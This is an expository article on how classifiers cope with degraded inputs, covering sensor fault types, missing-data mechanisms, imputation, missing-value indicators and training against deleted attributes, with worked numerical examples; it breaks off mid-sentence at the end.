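# How classifiers cope with noisy, sparse and missing inputs, and what their training data should cover

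## What degraded inputs are and why classifiers fail on them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts messages into wanted and unwanted. Engineers seldom write the sorting rule by hand. They collect a training set of examples whose classes are already known, and a learning algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those classes. The known class of each example is its label, and the measured properties that the rule uses are the attributes, often called features. For a wristband that tells walking from cycling, the attributes might be heart rate, skin temperature and acceleration, and the label is what the wearer was actually doing.

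Classifiers are usually judged by accuracy, which Kohavi and Provost (1998), in *Glossary of Terms*, define as the rate of correct predictions that a model makes over a data set. Developers usually estimate it on an independent test set that played no part in the learning. The error rate is the rate of incorrect predictions. Both numbers describe performance on inputs like those in the test set. If the test set comes from the same careful recording sessions as the training set, the result is clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on undegraded inputs. But a clinic that ran every test on every patient while gathering its training data will not do so in daily use, and some of the results it does get will be wrong. Dekel and Shamir, in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, start from the observation that a classifier in a real system often faces noise that its training data never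 contained.

### Kinds of degraded input

A degraded input is noisy, cluttered, sparse, interrupted, faulty or partly missing compared with what the sensor normally produces. A grainy picture from a cheap camera is degraded for a classifier trained on studio photographs, but ordinary for one trained on that camera's pictures.

- *Noisy* inputs carry random fluctuations on top of the true value. A phone camera at dusk gathers so little light that the picture comes out speckled.
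- *Cluttered* inputs contain signals from things other than the object of interest. A car's radar among steel crash barriers picks up their reflections too, and some of these look like vehicles that are not there.
- *Sparse* inputs have fewer readings than usual. LiDAR, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, returns fewer points in fog because droplets scatter the light.
- *Interrupted* inputs have a gap in the middle. A chest strap that measures heart rate loses contact with the skin for ten seconds and then finds it again.
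- *Missing* inputs lack an attribute altogether. The battery in a weather station's humidity sensor has died, so today's record has temperature and pressure and an empty field for humidity.

One cause can produce several of these at once, and it need not affect all sensors equally. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of faults in the cameras, LiDAR and radar on self-driving cars, describes how fog washes out the contrast of camera images and thins the LiDAR data but barely affects the radar. Radar has other faults, mainly echoes that bounce off several surfaces and show up as "ghost targets".

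Researchers who want to study degradation under control apply corruptions, which are defined alterations of an input that leave its correct label unchanged. A photograph of a dog with artificial snow over it is still a photograph of a dog. Each corruption has a severity, its strength on some stated scale. The best-known set comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, who applied 15 types at five severities each to a standard collection of photographs. They chose alterations with everyday causes: noise from low light, blur from a moving camera, frost on a lens or window. They also proposed a measure, corruption robustness, which is the probability of a right answer averaged over the corruptions. In their notation it is

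$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\right],$$

where *f* is the classifier, *x* an input with label *y* from the clean data *D*, and *c* a corruption from the set *C*. The average is supposed to weight each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the real world. So the measure concerns ordinary bad luck. Adversarial robustness is the separate matter of the worst small change that somebody could design against one particular classifier.

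### How sensors fail

A faulty sensor may keep producing numbers that look like measurements. *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Jesus, Casimiro and Oliveira, 2017) groups such failures by the values the sensor outputs, not by their cause inside the sensor. This grouping suits the present topic because a classifier receives only the values.

| Fault | What the readings do | Everyday example |
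|---|---|---|
| Offset (bias) | Differ from the truth by a constant amount | A bathroom scale that shows two kilograms with nobody on it |
| Drift | Move away from the truth as time passes | A gas sensor whose response changes as it ages |
| Saturation (trimming) | Follow the truth within a range and flatten out beyond it | A microphone that clips a shout |
| Stuck reading | Stay at one value whatever happens | A fuel gauge that always points to half full |
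| Dropout | Stop arriving | A wireless thermometer with a flat battery |

Jesus and colleagues add noise and occasional outliers to the list. They also file a sensor that stops reporting and a sensor that jams on an incorrect value under a single heading, "crash or jammed". An engineer has good reason to do so, as both sensors need replacing. For a classifier the two differ enormously, as the arithmetic below will show. ("Dropout" has a second meaning to watch for: sensor dropout is a training method that removes whole sensor channels at random, so that the model learns to work without them.)

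The size of such errors varies widely. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) cites aerospace studies in which the constant bias ranged from 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value. Slow changes can be much smaller. According to a data sheet quoted in *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019), the gain (the factor by which a sensor converts the measured quantity into a signal) of electrochemical sensors drifts by no more than 5% a year. A classifier that worked at installation could therefore get worse over several years without any sudden fault.

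*An Open-Source Wireless Sensor Node Platform with Active Node-Level Reliability* separates hard faults, after which a sensor node stops working or communicating, from soft faults, after which it continues to communicate but may send corrupted data. The rest of the network detects a hard fault easily because messages stop. Soft faults are much harder to detect, and the paper considers them the more severe threat. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on faults in smart homes, defines stuck readings as readings that remain constant for longer than expected, at a value that may lie inside the normal operating range. When it does, no check on a single reading can catch the fault, which shows only in the sequence of readings, where the variation has dropped to zero.

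Engineers sometimes deliberately turn wrong values into missing ones, which is often worthwhile. Jesus and colleagues point out that communication protocols generally check messages for corruption and discard the damaged ones, leaving a gap instead of a false number.

Possenti and colleagues sort the same material into five categories by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. The environmental category may confuse readers of the safety standards. Under the international standard on the functional safety of road vehicles, a LiDAR that returns few points in heavy rain has no fault, because it is working as built in conditions that exceed its abilities. The classifier gets a thin cloud of points whether the sensor is broken or limited by conditions, so Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for both. But the distinction has affected the available data. They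 report that public driving datasets on adverse conditions concentrate on weather and largely underrepresent hardware, calibration, firmware and compound faults.

### Why values go missing

The reason a value is missing also matters. Dropped messages, skipped tests and dead batteries all leave the same empty field, which may or may not carry information depending on the cause. Statisticians, following Donald Rubin, distinguish three poorly named mechanisms by which values go missing.

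Some notation helps. Dumelle, Trangucci and colleagues (2025), in *Missing data in ecology*, write *Y* for the complete table of values, including those nobody got to see, and *R* for a table of the same shape with a 1 wherever a value is present and a 0 wherever it is absent. One example's row of *R* is its missingness pattern. The mechanism is the relation between *R* and *Y*:

- Values are *missing completely at random* if the probability of the pattern does not depend on any value in *Y*. A radio glitch wipes out one message in a hundred, whatever the message contains.
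- Values are *missing at random* if the probability depends on *Y* only through the observed values. Heavy rain disrupts a thermometer's radio link, and a rain gauge next to it, connected by cable, records the rain. Among hours of equal rainfall, the lost temperatures are like the surviving ones.
- Values are *missing not at random* if the probability depends on the missing value itself, even after allowing for everything observed. A flood carries off the gauge that was measuring the flood.

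The middle case, missing at random, causes the most confusion because it permits large systematic differences between missing and recorded values. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random*, simulated blood-pressure records in which young people without heart disease had a mean systolic pressure of 110 and an 80% chance of a missing reading. Elderly people with heart disease had a mean of 135 and a 10% chance. The missing pressures are therefore much lower on average than the recorded ones. Yet among people of the same age group and disease status, the missing and recorded pressures have the same distribution, so the values count as missing at random given those two facts. Weight is not missing at random in this sense, because doctors are more likely to weigh patients who look overweight. Even among patients whose records are otherwise alike,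 those without a recorded body-mass index therefore tend to have a lower one.

The data alone cannot show which missingness mechanism is at work, because that depends on values nobody recorded. Bhaskaran and Smeeth call "missing at random" fundamentally untestable, and Dumelle and colleagues consider such assumptions hard or impossible to evaluate directly. The case for a mechanism has to rest on knowledge of the equipment and the people who use it. The convenient assumption that values are missing "completely at random" is rarely safe, and *Missing Value Imputation of Wireless Sensor Data for Environmental Monitoring* describes it as often strong and unrealistic.

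These definitions were developed for a different task, estimating averages and effects from incomplete tables. A classifier can also fail when the pattern of missing values changes. It may have correctly learned that a missing blood-pressure reading points to a healthy young patient. If the clinic then starts measuring everyone, and readings are missing only because a cuff is broken, a missing reading gives no information about the patient. A change in which attributes go missing, how often, or why is called a missingness shift.

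### Distribution shift and coverage

Missingness shift is one kind of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. A learning algorithm looks for the rule with the fewest errors on the training distribution, so training doesn't reward it for handling inputs that the distribution lacks. Noise, clutter and faults change which readings go with which class, so the learned rule can be wrong even if every training example was correct. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) describe sensor failures as distribution shifts that models have rarely been trained to handle.

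Coverage is the extent to which the training data represents the conditions a classifier meets in use, and their combinations. Combinations make full coverage hard. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as fog, darkness, a dirty lens or a loose cable, give 1,024 possible states, and no recording campaign will capture them all.

One way to raise coverage is augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples and keeps their labels. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) is an early demonstration of the idea. Its method has the effect of training on examples with randomly blanked-out attributes. Handwritten-digit classifiers trained this way coped better with test images in which random pixels were switched off. Such training changes how the model uses each attribute, as an example small enough to work out by hand can show.

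### A worked example with two sensors

Suppose the class is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two sensors measure it with independent, normally distributed errors. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for sensor A and 1 for sensor B. When the class is +1, about two-thirds of sensor A's readings fall between 0.5 and 1.5, and about two-thirds of sensor B's fall between 0 and 2.

A linear rule multiplies each reading by a weight, adds up the results, and answers +1 if the sum is above zero. The best weight for a sensor here is 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of its error (the square of the standard deviation). A reading *a* multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by exp(2*a*/σ²). For independent readings these factors multiply, so the exponents add, and each reading enters the sum in proportion to 1/σ². The weights are therefore 1/0.25 = 4 for A and 1/1 = 1 for B. A good learning algorithm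 with plenty of clean data will learn weights close to these.

For any pair of positive weights, the error rate is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{w_A+w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^2\sigma_A^2+w_B^2\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. With weights 4 and 1 the sum averages 5 for class +1, and its standard deviation is √(16 × 0.25 + 1) = 2.24. The noise has to push the sum down by 2.24 standard deviations to cause a mistake, which happens 1.3% of the time.

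If A's surroundings become noisy and add random error with standard deviation 2, the variance of A's error rises from 0.25 to 4.25. The sum still averages 5, but its standard deviation rises to √(16 × 4.25 + 1) = 8.31, and the rule errs 27.4% of the time. With the old weights, using both sensors is therefore worse than using B alone, which would err only 15.9% of the time.

If the algorithm learns again from data recorded in the noisy condition, the weights become 1/4.25 = 0.24 for A and 1 for B, and the error falls to 13.3%. The original increase, from 1.3% to 27.4%, therefore has two parts. About 12 points are the price of the noise: the readings simply contain less information about the class, and no rule can do better. The other 14 points come from weights that suited a sensor that A no longer is. Better training can recover only those 14. (It is also worth noticing that 13.3% beats 15.9%.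 A very noisy sensor is still worth a little, provided it has a small weight.)

In practice the condition usually varies. Suppose A is clean half the time and noisy the other half. The table compares three ways of dealing with this.

| Rule | Error when A is clean | Error when A is noisy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from clean data only (4 to 1) | 1.3% | 27.4% | 14.3% |
| Best single linear rule for the mix (about 0.6 to 1) | 6.3% | 15.7% | 11.0% |
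| One rule for each condition, with the condition known | 1.3% | 13.3% | 7.3% |

Training on both conditions lowers the average error from 14.3% to 11.0%, but the resulting compromise rule makes nearly five times as many mistakes on clean inputs as the specialised one. Knowing which condition an input comes from helps more than training on both, and it doesn't reduce clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention image classifiers that apply this principle by using a separate expert for each corruption, and note that the method assumes the designers know the corruptions beforehand.

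A more flexible model can make up part of the difference without being told which readings are noisy. Sensor A would almost never read 4 in the clean condition, so a reading of 4 is a strong sign of noise, and a nonlinear rule can give it less influence than a reading of 1. For the half-and-half mix, the best possible rule of any shape errs 9.6% of the time. That closes only about two fifths of the gap between 11.0% and 7.3%, because most noisy readings fall in the same range as clean ones.

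The proportions also matter. If A is noisy only a tenth of the time, the rule from clean data averages 3.9% error, and the best single linear rule for that mix averages 3.8%. If the condition is known, the average error falls to 2.5%. Including a rare condition in the training set at its natural frequency may therefore change a simple model very little. The average also hides the error in the rare noisy hours, which is still around 26%.

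Unlike noise, a constant offset destroys no information. If A is otherwise healthy but reads 1 too high, the rule with weights 4 and 1 errs 16.4% of the time, getting about a third of the −1 cases wrong and almost none of the +1 cases. Subtracting 1 from each reading of A, or retraining on data with the same offset, returns the error to 1.3%. Drift is harder to handle mainly because the amount to subtract keeps changing.

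If A's reading is missing, the rule needs a number in its place. Filling the gap with a constant or an estimate is called imputation. If we fill in 0, the average of A over both classes, the sum is just B's reading and the error is 15.9%, the lowest possible without A. Zero works because it is halfway between the two classes, so it favors neither. If the sensor were scaled so that the classes were centered at 0 and 2, filling in 0 would count as strong evidence for the class at 0. Many data pipelines write zeros into empty fields without anyone checking what zero means on that scale.

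Finally, suppose A sticks at +1. The weighted sum is now 4 plus B's reading, so the rule answers −1 only if B reads below −4. When the true class is −1, that happens about once in 740 cases. The rule therefore gets almost every −1 wrong and errs 49.9% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Sensor B still works, but its weight is too small to correct the error. A range check would not detect the fault, because +1 is a typical reading for A. In experiments by Brandt and colleagues, too, a stuck channel was on average the most damaging of ten kinds of fault.

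Detecting faults is well worth doing, since a monitor that recognises the jam and replaces the reading with 0 cuts the error from 49.9% to 15.9%. If faults can't be detected, one can still limit in advance the damage that any single sensor can do. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) warns against putting too much weight on one input, partly because sensors can fail. With equal weights on A and B, the error falls from 49.9% to 26.1% in the jammed state and from 27.4% to 19.1% in the noisy state, but rises from 1.3% to 3.7% on clean inputs. Globerson and Roweis thought that simply spreading the weight more evenly was too generic a remedy, since it takes no account of which inputs might fail or how.

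In the example, the errors of A and B are independent, so B deserves the same weight whether or not A is present, and a neutral constant is enough to fill the gap. This makes imputation look better than it often is, because real attributes are usually correlated. If three sensors share a source of error, losing one generally changes the best weights for the other two, and then no constant in the empty field will give the best answer.

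## What statistical theory says about missing attributes

*Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses an example like the following to show that the best prediction rule depends on which attributes are present. Suppose two thermometers in the same room always agree, and a rule adds up several readings with weight 2 on the first thermometer and 3 on the second. If either thermometer fails, the other should get a weight of 5, because its reading can stand in for both.

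Write *y* for the label, *x*<sub>obs</sub> for the attributes that are present, *x*<sub>mis</sub> for those that are missing, and *r* for the missingness pattern. The quantity a classifier should estimate is

$$P(y \mid x_{\text{obs}}, r),$$

the probability of each label given the observed values and the fact that the other values are absent. No rule that has only this information can make fewer errors than one that always picks the most probable label.

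The most direct method is to train one model for each pattern of missing attributes. But *d* attributes, each present or absent, give 2<sup>*d*</sup> patterns, which is 1,024 for ten attributes and about a billion for thirty. Real data sets contain far fewer patterns, but still often have too few examples of each. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, studied 678 accident patients in Bordeaux whose records had four attributes, three of them sometimes missing. Of the eight patterns, the most common, with nothing missing, covered 424 patients, and the rarest covered two. For all five patterns with fewer than 50 patients, the separate models predicted severe injury less well than a method that filled in the missing values, although the comparison is rough with groups this small.

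One way to get more training examples for each pattern's model is to use every example that has at least the required attributes. This also covers patterns that never occurred in training. However, it mixes examples with different patterns, and Catoire and colleagues show that it does not in general give the right probabilities, even with unlimited data.

### Averaging over the missing values

Marginalisation needs only one classifier, trained on complete inputs. When an attribute is missing, the method computes the classifier's prediction for each value the attribute might have had, then averages the predictions, giving more weight to likelier values.

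The formula follows from two rules of probability. The chance of a label together with a particular missing value is the product

$$P(y, x_{\text{mis}} \mid x_{\text{obs}}) = P(y \mid x_{\text{obs}}, x_{\text{mis}})\; p(x_{\text{mis}} \mid x_{\text{obs}}).$$

Adding this up over all possible missing values leaves the probability of the label alone:

$$P(y \mid x_{\text{obs}}) = \int P(y \mid x_{\text{obs}}, x_{\text{mis}})\; p(x_{\text{mis}} \mid x_{\text{obs}})\, dx_{\text{mis}}.$$

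The first factor under the integral is the ordinary classifier. The second is a model of how the attributes are related, which most classifiers do not contain, so it must be estimated separately.

This formula leaves out the pattern *r*, which makes no difference if two conditions hold. First, given the observed values, the pattern adds no information about the missing ones (the condition called missing at random). Second, given all the attributes, the pattern adds no information about the label. If either condition fails, the formula still gives the probability of the label given the observed values, but that is no longer the target set out above.

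Ahmad and Tresp, in *Some Solutions to the Missing Feature Problem in Vision*, use a picture to explain why the average has to run over all values. Six classes occupy six regions of a plane, and only the vertical coordinate of a new input is known. Three of the regions lie side by side at that height, so if nothing else is known, each of their classes should get a probability of one third. Filling in the mean of the horizontal coordinate puts the input in the middle region, and the classifier gives that class a probability near 1. Any other single value would also be wrong. If most examples at that height belong to the left-hand region, its class should get the highest probability, which is why the average needs the second factor.

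They tested the method on hand gestures. A computer model of a hand produced 624 poses for each of seven gestures, and the classifiers received ten attributes giving the positions of the five fingertips. On complete test inputs, a conventional neural network had the best accuracy, at 93.3%, and a network of Gaussian (bell-shaped) units, placed to follow the density of the training data, reached 91.4%. The order reversed when attributes were missing, so accuracy on complete inputs was a poor guide to accuracy on incomplete ones. With half the attributes missing, the Gaussian network still ranked the right gesture among its top two 90% of the time. It did better than the others, which had no good estimate of how the fingertips move together. Gaussian units also make the integral easy, because integrating over a missing attribute means dropping it from each unit's formula. Most other models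 need many sampled values to compute the integral for each prediction.

Marginalisation also covers noisy attributes. If *z* is a noisy reading of a true value *t*, and *p*(*z* | *t*) describes the noise, then

$$P(y \mid x_{\text{obs}}, z) = \frac{\int P(y \mid x_{\text{obs}}, t)\; p(x_{\text{obs}}, t)\; p(z \mid t)\, dt}{\int p(x_{\text{obs}}, t)\; p(z \mid t)\, dt}.$$

The average gives more weight to true values that could plausibly have produced the reading. If the noise is so strong that every true value explains the reading equally well, *p*(*z* | *t*) cancels and the formula reduces to the one for missing values. A missing attribute is thus an attribute with unlimited noise. In the two-sensor example, the formula for noisy values gives the same rule as retraining on noisy data, without needing noisy training examples. It requires knowing that sensor A has become noisy and by how much,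 and it assumes that the noise does not depend on the class or the other attributes.

### Filling in the gap and then learning

Imputation bases the prediction on one filled-in value instead of averaging predictions over the values the attribute could have. This can fail badly even when the filled-in value seems like a good guess. Suppose an attribute *x* is 0 in 1% of examples and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal chance. The label is "near zero" when *x* is 0 and "far from zero" otherwise, and a classifier trained on complete data gets every complete input right. Now one reading in five goes missing completely at random. The software fills each gap with 0, the mean of *x*, because no other constant has a smaller expected squared error. The classifier then answers "near zero" and is wrong for 99% of the inputs with a gap.

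| Method | Errors over all inputs |
|---|---|
| Learn from complete data, fill gaps with 0 | 19.8% |
| Learn from complete data, average over the possible values | 0.2% |
| Learn from data with gaps, after filling them with 0 | 1.0% |
| Learn from data with gaps, after filling them with 5 | 0.2% |

Averaging over the possible values of *x* removes nearly all the error, because 99% of them lead to "far from zero". The remaining 0.2% error comes from zeros that went missing, which no method can recover. Training on data with gaps filled by 0 also helps a great deal, because the classifier learns that an input of 0 usually has the label "far from zero", but it then misclassifies the genuine zeros. Filling the gaps with 5 works as well as any method can. Although 5 is a terrible guess at *x*, *x* is never 5, so the classifier can tell a gap from a reading.

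*Beyond Impute-Then-Regress* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, 2021) also concludes, more generally, that filled-in values should be "as conspicuous as possible" for prediction. Statisticians who estimate averages and effects instead want filled-in values to be as close as possible to the missing ones, which is why they have long warned against filling in the mean.

The formal results concern Bayes consistency. A learning method is Bayes consistent if its error rate falls to the lowest that any rule could achieve as the training data grows without limit. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and Varoquaux, 2019) proved that filling gaps with a constant such as the mean, then learning from the result, is consistent when the missingness is not informative. Bertsimas and colleagues extended the analysis to other ways of filling in, to discrete attributes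 and to values missing not at random. They worked with a single incomplete attribute and expected the argument to carry over to several. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse, Scornet and Varoquaux, 2021) gives the broadest result. As Catoire and colleagues summarise it, almost any fixed way of computing the filled-in value from the observed ones is consistent, whatever the reason for the gaps.

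That sounds like permission to fill in anything, and the conditions matter more than the headline:

- *The learner must be flexible.* It has to treat the filled-in value as a signal and respond to it differently from its neighbours. A linear rule has one weight per attribute and cannot. Catoire and colleagues left constant filling out of their own comparison of linear models for this reason.
- *The data must be unlimited.* The learner has to work out a suitable response to each pattern, so the billion patterns of thirty attributes come back as a demand for examples.
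- *The training data must contain the gaps*, filled by the same method as in use. The first row of the table shows what happens otherwise.
- *The missingness must be the same in training and in use.* If it changes, the learned response to a filled-in value may no longer fit.

Simple filling can also do little harm when training data are limited. Tresp, Ahmad and Neuneier (1994), in *Training Neural Networks with Deficient Data*, showed that replacing a missing attribute with its mean is acceptable if the quantity to predict depends linearly on the attributes and the missing attribute is independent of the others, although the predictions become more variable. Outside these conditions, using the mean can damage training. A badly wrong filled-in value produces a large error, and the learning algorithm changes the weights to reduce it, although the true input was probably different. Tresp and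 colleagues therefore averaged each training step over the possible true inputs, giving more weight to those that agreed with the known outcome. In a test on house prices, incomplete examples improved the predictions when treated this way, but filling in the mean gave worse results than discarding the incomplete examples.

Multiple imputation avoids the trouble with single guesses by randomly drawing several plausible values for each gap. It makes a prediction with each and averages the results, which is marginalisation by sampling. Josse and colleagues proved that a predictor designed for complete inputs can predict optimally on incomplete ones in this way. This takes more computing time, since every new input with a gap needs many predictions.

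None of these methods adds information. For linear models that predict a number, Liu, Zachariah and Stoica (2019), in *Robust Prediction when Features are Missing*, show that estimating the missing attribute from the others and then using the estimate gives exactly the same answer as ignoring the attribute from the start. They also show that a rule with the lowest average error can make large errors when the missing value is extreme. Their remedy blends in a more cautious rule when the observed attributes suggest an extreme value. In a simulation, it cut the squared error in extreme cases by 71% and raised it by 30% elsewhere. On ten years of air-quality data, the reduction was about 11% and the increase 0.4%.

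### Missing-value indicators

A missing-value indicator is an extra attribute that is 1 when a value is missing and 0 when it is present. With it, the learner does not have to infer from a filled-in number that the original value was missing.

If the software fills gaps with 0, an indicator in a linear rule only adds a fixed amount to the sum when the attribute is missing. This is the same as letting the learning algorithm choose the best constant to fill in. The other attributes' weights do not change, so the indicator does not solve the problem of the two thermometers. To raise the first thermometer's weight from 2 to 5 when the second fails, the rule also needs the product of the second thermometer's indicator and the first thermometer's reading. With thirty attributes there are 870 such products. Zhu and colleagues note that when attributes depend on each other in more complicated ways,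 even a linear relation can require products of many indicators, and the number of terms is again 2<sup>*d*</sup>. Bertsimas and colleagues propose a series of linear models between the two extremes, which let the weights vary with the pattern to different degrees.

Decision trees, which reach an answer through yes-or-no questions about one attribute at a time, can use missingness more naturally. At each question, the learning algorithm can choose which branch inputs with a gap should take, or it can make the question whether the value is missing. After comparing several ways to handle gaps in trees, Josse and colleagues recommend this method, which they call "missing incorporated in attribute", because it works whether or not the missingness is informative.

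### Whether to use the fact that a value is missing

A missingness indicator can help only if the fact that a value is missing is itself predictive, and that may change. Catoire and colleagues describe a model that predicts severe brain injury partly from whether a patient takes blood thinners. Patients with a brain injury often cannot say which medicines they take, so a blank field is a sign of injury. The model could estimate the probability of injury given the observed values and the pattern of missing values, or given the observed values alone. Catoire and colleagues call the first target missingness-conditional and the second missingness-unconditional.

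In an invented example, 20% of patients have a brain injury, and 60% of the injured and 10% of the others cannot name their medicines, which leaves that field blank. The medicines themselves are assumed to be unrelated to the injury. Then 60% of the patients with a blank field are injured, against 10% of the rest. A model that uses the pattern of blanks predicts an injury exactly when the field is blank, while a model that ignores it assigns everyone a 20% risk and always predicts "no injury". Later the hospital starts to take the list of medicines from pharmacy records, and a technical fault leaves a random 20% of the fields blank.

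| Model | Errors before the change | Errors after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the pattern | 16% | 32% |
| Ignores the pattern | 20% | 20% |

Using the missingness pattern gains 4 percentage points while the old recording habits last and loses 12 when they end. On these numbers, using it is worthwhile only if the chance of such a change is below one in four. The change also affects patients with complete records, because the first model has learned that a filled-in field means a 10% risk, and after the change the true risk is 20%. Missingness shift can therefore cause errors even when the developer expects complete data in use.

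In this example the values are missing at random, because the gaps depend only on the injury, which the training records contain. But the injury is also the label, which isn't available at prediction time, so a blank field is still informative. Knowing that values are missing at random therefore isn't enough to tell whether the pattern of gaps matters to a classifier. Catoire and colleagues give the condition for ignoring the pattern, which is that the label must be independent of it once the observed values are known.

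Ignoring the pattern of missing values isn't always possible either. To learn the risk among everyone who takes blood thinners, a model would need to include the patients who take them but couldn't say so. The records don't show who those patients were, so the model has to rely on an assumption about the missingness mechanism. But a model can learn the probability given both the recorded values and the pattern directly from the data, because every record contains both. Catoire and colleagues checked this in simulations with two attributes, a numerical outcome and five missingness mechanisms. The methods that used the pattern came close to the lowest possible error under all five. Multiple imputation without indicators came close to the best prediction that ignores the pattern under three of the mechanisms but not under the other two.

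The hospital data from Catoire and colleagues is weak evidence about whether the pattern of missing values carried information. They measured each method by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. Separate models for each pattern scored 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228, and multiple imputation with indicators 0.299. Catoire and colleagues take this to suggest that the pattern carried information. But 21.7% of the patients had a severe injury, and predicting a risk of 21.7% for every patient would have scored 0.170. Both imputation methods did worse than that, so their models probably fitted badly, and we can learn little from the comparison about how much the pattern helped. Catoire and colleagues themselves suspect that the version with indicators did worse because it lacked product terms.

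They also did not test missingness shift, the main argument for ignoring the pattern. Zhu and colleagues studied it formally. They assume that the relation between the complete attributes and the label stays fixed, that the label does not depend on the pattern once all attributes are known, and that values are missing at random. Under these assumptions, the shift changes only the frequency of the patterns, and the best prediction for each pattern stays the same. Such changes are fairly common. For example, in a Chinese data set of traffic speeds that they cite, 37% of the values were missing in the first half of the year and 23% in the second.

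A second theorem by Zhu and colleagues establishes that a learned model can still fail after a shift of this harmless kind. Suppose both thermometers were always present during training. A rule with weight 5 on the first and 0 on the second would then make exactly the same predictions as the rule with weights 2 and 3, and no amount of data from that period could distinguish them. If the first thermometer later fails, the 5-and-0 rule loses the only thermometer it uses. Zhu and colleagues try to prevent this by training one network to compute the weights of another from the pattern, and by reweighting the training examples so that patterns and values look unrelated.

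### Training against the worst deletion

One can also prepare for lost attributes without any model of how they go missing. Globerson and Roweis in 2006, and Dekel and Shamir two years later, trained linear classifiers as if an opponent deleted the most damaging attributes from each example. In Dekel and Shamir's version, every attribute *j* has a value *v<sub>j</sub>* that expresses how important it is, and the opponent may delete any set whose values add up to at most *N*. With labels +1 and −1, weights *w<sub>j</sub>* and a constant *b*, training tries to keep the quantity

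$$\min_{J}\; y\Big(b+\sum_{j\in J} w_j x_j\Big)$$

above zero by a safe margin for as many examples as possible, where *J* ranges over the sets of attributes that the opponent may leave in place.

Training a classifier to withstand deleted attributes spreads its weight across many of them. Suppose one rule uses ten attributes that each add 1 to the sum in favour of the right label, and another uses a single attribute that adds 10. Both sums are 10 when nothing is missing, but deleting one attribute leaves the first rule with 9 and the second with 0. Nothing in standard methods favours the first rule, and methods that look for a few strong attributes favour the second. Dekel and Shamir also cap the size of any single weight.

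Dekel and Shamir compared a classifier trained against deletions with a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier that seeks the widest gap between the classes. Each of their 1,000 examples had 20 ordinary attributes that predicted the label, except that 20% of the labels were flipped at random, plus two attributes that were exact copies of the label. The support vector machine made no errors on the test set with one copy removed. With both removed it erred 47.7% of the time, close to guessing, because it had put nearly all its weight on them. The classifier trained against deletions erred 22% of the time, just above the unavoidable 20%. It had an advantage, though, because Dekel and Shamir gave the two copies a value of 10 each and the other attributes a value of 1, which identified the attributes that were risky to rely on.

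Protecting against deletions takes more computation. With thirty attributes and five deletions, the opponent has 142,506 choices for every example. Dekel and Shamir found a reformulation whose size grows only with the number of examples times the number of attributes, but they still had to split the larger training sets into chunks. A faster algorithm of theirs seemed to lose some accuracy. Protection also worsens performance on clean inputs, as with the equal weights in the two-sensor example. How much protection is worthwhile depends on *N*, which theory does not supply.

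The same training also protects against some wrong values. If *N* attributes turn into independent random noise with an average of zero, their errors partly cancel, and their sum grows only in proportion to √*N*. The evidence from the unaffected attributes grows in proportion to their number, so with many overlapping attributes it outweighs the noise. Dekel and Shamir give a formal guarantee of this for classifiers trained with a large enough margin. The cancelling depends on the errors being independent. If a power fault pushed fifty sensors in the same direction, their errors would add up and the guarantee would not apply.

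### Learning to avoid attributes that go missing

Spreading the weights makes a classifier use more attributes, so more of its inputs lack at least one of them. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, instead trained models to need missing values as rarely as possible, partly because missing-value indicators nearly double the number of attributes and make a model hard to read.

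They define the missingness reliance ρ(*h*) of a model *h* as the share of inputs for which the model has to look up at least one missing value. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[L(y, h(x))] + \alpha\,\rho(h),$$

where *L* is the usual penalty for wrong predictions and α sets the price of relying on a gap. In a linear model, this becomes an extra charge on the weight of each attribute in proportion to how often it is missing. In a decision tree, each question costs more if many of the examples that reach it lack the answer.

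Trees have an advantage here because they can test an attribute only where it is likely to be present. One example in the paper is the diagnosis of cognitive impairment. The ordinary tree began with a brain scan that 77% of patients had never had. The avoiding tree began with a cognitive test and used the scan only for patients with low scores, all of whom had had one. This matched the order in which doctors had worked, since they had used the test to decide whether to order the scan. The avoiding tree's AUC was 0.73, against 0.74 for the ordinary tree. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

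Results on four data sets, here as percentages, show how the bargain varies:

| Task | Type of model | AUC, ordinary → avoiding | Reliance, ordinary → avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of diagnosis in suspected dementia | Random forest (many separate trees) | 75.0 → 78.0 | 66.1 → 3.2 |
| High blood pressure | Linear | 85.1 → 84.5 | 100.0 → 0.4 |
| Life expectancy above the median | Linear | 98.7 → 97.7 | 63.4 → 21.0 |
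| Credit risk | Boosted trees (added one after another) | 78.4 → 75.6 | 69.3 → 5.9 |

The losses in AUC come partly from the selection procedure. Stempfle and colleagues chose the model with the lowest reliance among those that reached at least 95% of the best AUC, which allowed for a small loss in advance. The gain on blood pressure was large because the survey had measured it with different equipment in different years, so the models could choose among near-substitutes.

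Where gaps have no structure, avoidance has a floor. If each attribute *j* goes missing independently and completely at random with probability *p<sub>j</sub>*, Stempfle and colleagues prove that

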